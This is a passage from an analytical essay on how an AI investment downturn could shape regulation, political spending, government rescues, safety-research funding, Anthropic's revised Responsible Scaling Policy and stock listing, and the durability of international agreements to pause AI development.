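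| Wisconsin (one measure) | Required voter approval for developments costing more than $450 million |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected extra reviews of industrial projects, including data centres |

The Wisconsin measure has the same threshold as the Janesville initiative, so the two are almost certainly the same. Some of the other votes were advisory. The 25-megawatt limit is strict, since a one-gigawatt campus uses 40 times as much.

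Several of the candidates who won that day also want limits on data centres. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction. James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, wants his state to end a tax exemption for data centres that could cost it $3.3 billion. Ruddock counts 13 states with data-centre votes, while Trapnell counts ten. Ruddock also warns that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

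AI shares fell sharply two days after the election, but the local votes alone will probably not stop much construction. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on land, designs and deposits before each vote. If it wins nine votes in ten, it wastes about $11 million for every project it can build. If it wins half, it wastes $100 million per project, which is still only about 1% of the cost of an $8 billion campus. Local bans will therefore probably affect where companies build more than how much they build. Statewide pauses would be more serious, because developers would lose many sites at once and might wait years for power elsewhere.

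### The theory of regulatory cycles

The votes against data centres came during a boom, but governments have more often tightened rules after a crash. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines ten famous financial booms and busts from 1720 onwards. During the booms, governments typically weakened rules and supervision, and often subsidised credit. After the crashes, voters almost always replaced the people in power, and their successors tightened the rules.

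The new rules did not always survive later booms. Britain's Bubble Act, which dates from the South Sea Bubble of 1720, prohibited forming joint-stock companies without official permission. Parliament repealed it in 1825, under intense lobbying, at the height of another bubble.

Dagher chose booms that ended in crashes, so the study cannot show how often governments loosen rules during booms that don't. Sweden's 1990s banking crisis fits the pattern least, and Dagher suggests that institutions less open to private interests may weaken the cycle.

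John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the pattern the "regulatory sine curve". *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) explains it with the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and give 100 million people a benefit worth $20 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while few people would spend an evening defending it for the sake of $20.

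*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that tighter regulation after a crisis depends on ambitious politicians, who find it worthwhile to organise an angry public and pass a law, but that once the anger fades, the industry wins exemptions, weaker enforcement and eventually amendments. After the 2008 crisis, for example, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed closer regulation on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion. Regulators drafted rules on bankers' incentive pay but had not adopted any by 2018.

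Elections can also help produce the cycle. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation to distinguish themselves from incompetent ones.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that rules accumulate with each crisis instead of tightening and loosening in a cycle. The American system of checks and balances, she writes, makes crisis laws hard to repeal. The Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from the securities business, gives both views some support. Congress passed it in 1933 and repealed it only in 1999, but regulators had been loosening it since the 1980s.

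### Did the dot-com bust produce the right rules?

The dot-com boom and bust broadly fits Coffee's theory. Congress loosened telecom rules in 1996 and repealed Glass-Steagall shortly before share prices peaked. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 and the telecom company WorldCom in July 2002, both after accounting frauds. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that month. The Nasdaq had been falling for more than two years by then, so Congress apparently needed scandals as well as losses to pass a law.

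One section of the act made auditors report on companies' internal controls, the checks that keep their accounts accurate. In 2004 a new audit regulator interpreted this as requiring a full audit of the controls, which was expensive for small companies. The regulator relaxed the standard in 2006, during the next boom, and in 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies. Coffee's cycle describes these changes well, but the requirement survived for larger companies, as Romano's ratchet would predict.

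Scholars still disagreed about the law's merits. Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* argues that research available in 2002 already showed its governance rules to be misguided. Brown's *Criticizing the Critics* (2006) replies that the act seems to have improved governance, but concedes that conclusive evidence was lacking on whether some provisions were worth their cost. The Cato Institute's *Sarbanes-Oxley Tax* objects that companies hid their troubles because they were already failing, so stricter accounting did not address the cause.

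None of these arguments is about the internet itself. Sarbanes-Oxley covered accounts, auditors and executives, but not online privacy or computer viruses, because those had not caused investors' losses.

An AI crash could have a similar result. Investors who lost money would want to know about off-balance-sheet leases, circular deals and the profits companies recorded on their stakes in AI laboratories. Congress could pass strict rules on all of these without reducing the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Disclosure rules might help a little if they required listed laboratories to tell investors about serious safety incidents.

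Coffee suggests that the reforms after 1929 lasted longer partly because the crash had obvious villains and the new laws prohibited what they had done. By that reasoning, a crash would lead to rules on the dangers of AI itself mainly if AI had visibly helped cause the crash, for example through a cyberattack on banks.

### Do the rules on AI follow the cycle?

At first, governments loosened rules as the AI boom grew. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months. Coffee had argued that European rules were relatively safe from lobbyists once in force, but most of these rules did not yet apply.

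The US government then became stricter while AI investment was still growing fast. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, though the order states that it creates no such requirement.

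This is good evidence that rules on AI can tighten without a crash, but weaker evidence that those rules will last, because a president can reverse an executive order much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

### Growth, political money and China

The economy's dependence on AI gives governments a reason to avoid strict rules. According to the Chinese news service 财联社, Michael Feroli, JPMorgan's chief US economist, warned that when an economy runs on one engine, people worry more about how well that engine is running. Sløk's estimate of AI's contribution to US growth is far larger than Redwood's, so how much politicians should worry depends on which estimate they believe.

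AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. AI political groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The rival network Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

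The spending achieved little. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in a primary there. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the South Carolina Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

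Olson's theory predicts that lobbyists will do worst on issues that voters care about, and by late 2026 many voters cared about data centres. The industry may have more success with details that few people follow, such as how a government tests models before release.

Opponents of regulation also argue that it would help China overtake the United States. This argument is weaker for some rules than for others. If leading American models are eight months ahead, a 30-day wait before release shortens that lead by an eighth at most, and the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime. A long pause in building data centres would shorten the lead much more.

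### Public opinion, harms and proposed bans

AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Reports of harm add to the pressure. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company that month, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry.

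Some politicians want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The bill had not become law by early December. Winning a local vote against a data centre is much easier than passing such a bill, which would need majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature.

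### What a bust would change

Even if a bust led AI companies to cut their investment in half, they could easily afford to spend as much on politics as before, including to fight stricter AI rules. The $79 million that AI groups spent on the elections is about a ten-thousandth of the five largest hyperscalers' expected capex for 2026.

A bust would probably weaken the industry's credibility more than its budget. Politicians who had defended tax breaks for data centres would have to explain the empty buildings, and households might be paying for unused grid equipment. But a bust would strengthen the argument that new rules would destroy jobs. Coffee notes that banks argued after 2008 that looser rules would create jobs and make borrowing easier. States competing for fewer projects might also offer developers larger tax breaks and faster permits.

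New rules could take a long time to arrive after a crash. Congress passed Dodd-Frank almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. A mild fall in investment would probably delay AI by only a few months, so models could be far more capable by the time Congress acted. Rules that officials had drafted and tested before the crash would have a better chance of keeping up with the technology.

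### Rescuing the financial system or rescuing AI developers

If a crash threatened banks, insurers or pension funds, governments would have a strong reason to step in, but they could do so without saving any AI company. Suppose several insurers have lent $20 billion to a neocloud that cannot repay them. A central bank could lend to the insurers so they would not have to sell other assets in a panic. The neocloud would still go bankrupt, and a new owner would run its chips. If the government guaranteed the neocloud's debts instead, the neocloud could keep borrowing and buying chips.

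Support for the financial system would help AI developers indirectly, without funding their next models. It would prevent a deep recession and so protect the advertising and software sales that pay for much of the hyperscalers' construction.

US officials have ruled out a rescue of AI developers, at least in public. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a guarantee for AI infrastructure loans, then said that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers, so others would replace one that failed. His argument is convincing if one company fails through its own mistakes, but much less so if they all run short of money at once.

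The government has also rescued industrial companies before. In 2008 and 2009 it lent money to General Motors and Chrysler, took stakes in both and made them restructure. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised.

A government that rescued an AI laboratory could demand safety tests or access to its models in return. But as a part-owner, it would lose money if strict rules reduced the laboratory's value. If it stepped in to stay ahead of China, it might also remove restraints to speed up the laboratory's work.

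Voters would probably resent an open rescue of AI developers. Coffee observes that Americans understood little of the financial regulation that followed 2008 but knew they disliked bailouts, and many now dislike data centres too. A government that wanted to help the developers might prefer to sign large defence contracts with them or buy computing power that nobody else wanted, because voters would be less likely to see either as a bailout.

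## How the cycle affects safety research and company commitments

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm or escape human control. Many of the companies and donors that pay for it hold much of their wealth in AI and technology shares, so safety budgets can shrink when those shares fall.

### Who pays for safety research

AI developers pay their own safety teams, which also need some of the company's chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models two places a company could get more computing power for safety: its customers and its capability research. Taking it from customers reduces sales but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time. A laboratory that has lost its investors would find it harder to take computing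 power from either.

Donors pay for much of the safety research done outside companies. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. If AI shares halve and its other investments fall by 20%, it has $6.5 billion left, and its yearly giving drops from $500 million to $325 million.

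Employees and founders of AI companies may soon give far more. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund and that its founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. If the company is worth $1.3 trillion, 5% of its stock is worth $65 billion. The 8% fall on Anthropic's second day of trading would have reduced that by about $5 billion. Only part of this money is likely to go to safety research.

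Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute depend on government budgets. A market fall would not affect them immediately, but a recession could lead to cuts later.

### Todd's warning about a crash

In 2024, Todd warned people working on AI safety to prepare for a crash in AI shares. He estimated from option prices that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. One reader used another measure from the options market and put the chance at about 5%. Nvidia's shares fell by almost half in autumn 2026.

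Todd expected donors to lose perhaps half of their capital as AI shares and their other investments fell together. People who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had believed in a bubble, and new safety laws would be harder to pass for some years. Cancelled projects and public criticism would then damage morale. But he also thought a 50% fall in AI shares might delay transformative AI by a couple of years, which would partly offset the harm.

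It is too early to judge his prediction about credibility. American voters backed limits on data centres days after technology shares fell sharply, but many were worried about electricity bills and noise rather than dangerous AI.

One reader replied that a crash would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Todd agreed that a long fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but thought that shares could crash without such a fall and that a cut in investment might take a couple of years to affect progress. Given the likely delay, the reader came to think a downward spiral was less probable. But Todd acknowledged that debt was funding more of the spending than when he wrote the essay.

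Other readers wanted safety donors to sell their AI shares, comparing them to climate donors who invest in oil. They worried that such donors would oppose a pause that reduced their own wealth. Todd shared the concern but thought selling could be very costly. If AI companies grew from 5% of a share index to half of it while other shares stayed flat, $100 in the index would become $190, while $100 in AI shares would become $1,900. A donor who held AI shares would therefore have much more to give if AI advanced quickly, when safety work might be most urgent.

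### The collapse of FTX

Safety organisations suddenly lost a major donor in November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founders financed the FTX Future Fund, which by the end of June that year had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants.

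Organisations that had already received money from FTX also risked losing it, because FTX's creditors could try to recover it. In 2023, the bankruptcy estate sought information about $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

Other donors were also poorer that year. Meta's shares fell by 64% in 2022, and Open Philanthropy cut its planned donations to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. Those charities mostly work on global health, so the cut shows how falling shares affect a donor's budget, but not how much safety research stopped.

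FTX also owned about 8% of Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says the estate sold the stake in 2024 for a reported $884 million, though that price covered only the first and larger part. Even if later share issues had halved the stake to 4%, it would have been worth more than $50 billion when Anthropic listed. FTX owed that money to its customers, so safety organisations had no claim on it, but the sale shows how much a forced seller can lose.

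An AI crash would probably reduce many donors' fortunes rather than wipe one out overnight, and Todd expected a smaller funding shortage than the one after FTX collapsed. He made that prediction before Anthropic's shares became such a large potential source of donations.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Competition for investors makes it expensive for one company to slow down alone. Suppose two laboratories each expect to raise $20 billion. One pauses for six months to make its model safer. Investors expect it to fall behind, so they give it $5 billion and its rival $35 billion. If both had paused, investors would have had no reason to move their money.

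Anthropic accepted this risk in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would become less able to do safety research. Anthropic's announcement of the policy (2026) added that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. According to Semafor's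 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
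- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic judges for itself whether either condition holds. The first will rarely hold while several laboratories are close together, though a bust that ruined Anthropic's rivals could make it easier to meet. The policy also requires risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, so outsiders get more information in exchange for a weaker promise.

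Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Both this policy change and OpenAI's cuts to testing time in 2025 came while investors were still eager to fund AI.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signers include Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Another signer, Nate Soares, runs an institute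 that wants to stop the race to superintelligence.

Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as the statement says, but the word "quietly" is unfair because the company published the new policy and its reasons.

### What the listing changes

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before its listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

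Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its board to put safety first more than it requires it to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the board's duty to balance profit with public benefit. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit. The duty might matter most in a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he would run the site badly. A public benefit corporation's directors could weigh such concerns against the price.

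Ordinary shareholders also have little power to change Anthropic's course. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members should have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many of these founders and employees own a lot of stock, so they have the most to lose when the share price falls, even though they are best placed to resist pressure from it.

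Investors can still influence Anthropic by refusing to buy new shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to value it less. But Anthropic would not need new money immediately. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and that the listing would bring the total to about $210 billion. That would pay for more than five years of computing power at November's rate of spending, or about a year and a half if spending kept quadrupling every year.

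### How long could an agreement to pause last?

Governments could remove the disadvantage of pausing alone by making all the leading developers pause together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models such an agreement between two countries. An AI laboratory divides its compute among customers (i), capability research (x) and safety research (s):

i + x + s = 1

At full speed, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Total compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field:

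dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

Better models speed up research, so φ rises tenfold between those two points. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. Safety knowledge, S, and the monthly risk of catastrophe, λ, follow

dS/dt = 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × (s/0.05)^0.5]

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model with capability F, and k is the danger of developing a stronger one. A year of safety research at the 5% share reduces both dangers by about 64% at every later level of capability.

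The second country starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + 0.106 × (F − F_B)

F_B is its capability, a is the initial speed of its own research, and γ is half the growth rate of compute. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

Suppose both countries agree to pause capability research for three years. Their chips keep accumulating, so a follower that secretly resumes research after two years needs only 5.7 months to catch up. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. If inspectors would detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, cheating does not pay when

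m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, and each unit of m reduces that gain by 27, so neither country will accept m above about 0.056. The agreement therefore works only until month 18.9, after which w falls below 6.9 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would work only until month 10.9.

Slower growth in compute would make an agreement last longer. Gan's formula for two equally capable countries gives its last workable month as

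d = (1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) / (e^(6.89γ) − 1)]

This version assumes that a secret lead of 12 months' progress would be decisive. The table applies the formula to several growth rates, including those from the earlier examples of spending cuts.

| Yearly growth in compute | Last workable month |
| --- | --- |
| 16-fold (doubling every three months) | 7.8 |
| 4-fold (Gan's baseline) | 12.4 |
| 2.70-fold (2027 in the earlier example) | 16.1 |
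| 1.82-fold (after a 10% cut in spending) | 24.9 |

If compute stopped growing, the time to respond would not shrink at all.

The direction of this effect is more believable than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and took the model's main risk figure, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a published scenario. With that scenario's own risks, the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the main example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. The model also treats growth in compute as fixed, although a pause would probably discourage investment and so help the agreement last.

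### Would a downturn help safety?

Extra time helps only if safety work continues. Suppose a downturn delays a laboratory from reaching a dangerous level of capability by five months, from 12 months to 17. With an unchanged safety budget, researchers would learn about 42% more in that time. By Gan's formula, the laboratory could cut its safety compute by about 83% and still learn as much as it would have without the delay. But the formula assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If learning were proportional to safety compute, a cut of more than 29% would cancel the benefit of the delay.

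A laboratory short of cash might well cut safety research, because customers notice a missing product sooner than missing research. It might keep safety work that also improves its products, such as preventing misuse, and drop studies of dangers that models do not pose yet.

A downturn would also make skilled researchers easier to hire, but nonprofits might not be able to afford them. If a nonprofit's donations fell by 35%, as in the foundation example, and salaries fell by 20%, it could afford to employ about 19% fewer people.

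A downturn's effect on competition depends on which developers lose funding. If all the leading developers did, each would have less reason to fear falling behind, but if only some did, those developers might take more risks to catch up. In Gan's model, a rule that slows only the leading country when its AI is already very capable raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the trailing country catches up at the most dangerous stage.

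Progress could also surge when funding returned. Suppose developers freeze budgets for their largest training runs for two years, while a dollar buys 45% more compute each year and algorithms become twice as efficient each year. The same budget would then buy the equivalent of about 8.4 times as much training compute. If developers used these gains all at once, safety researchers would have fewer intermediate models to study. The jump would be smaller if, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues, a shortage of compute also makes algorithms improve more slowly.

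A mild fall in investment would probably help safety a little, provided laboratories and donors protected their safety budgets. A deep slump would more likely harm it, because both would be short of money at once. Donors could reduce that danger by holding the money for two or three years of promised grants in cash or government bonds. They would give up some gains if AI shares kept rising, but the organisations they support could keep their researchers through a crash.
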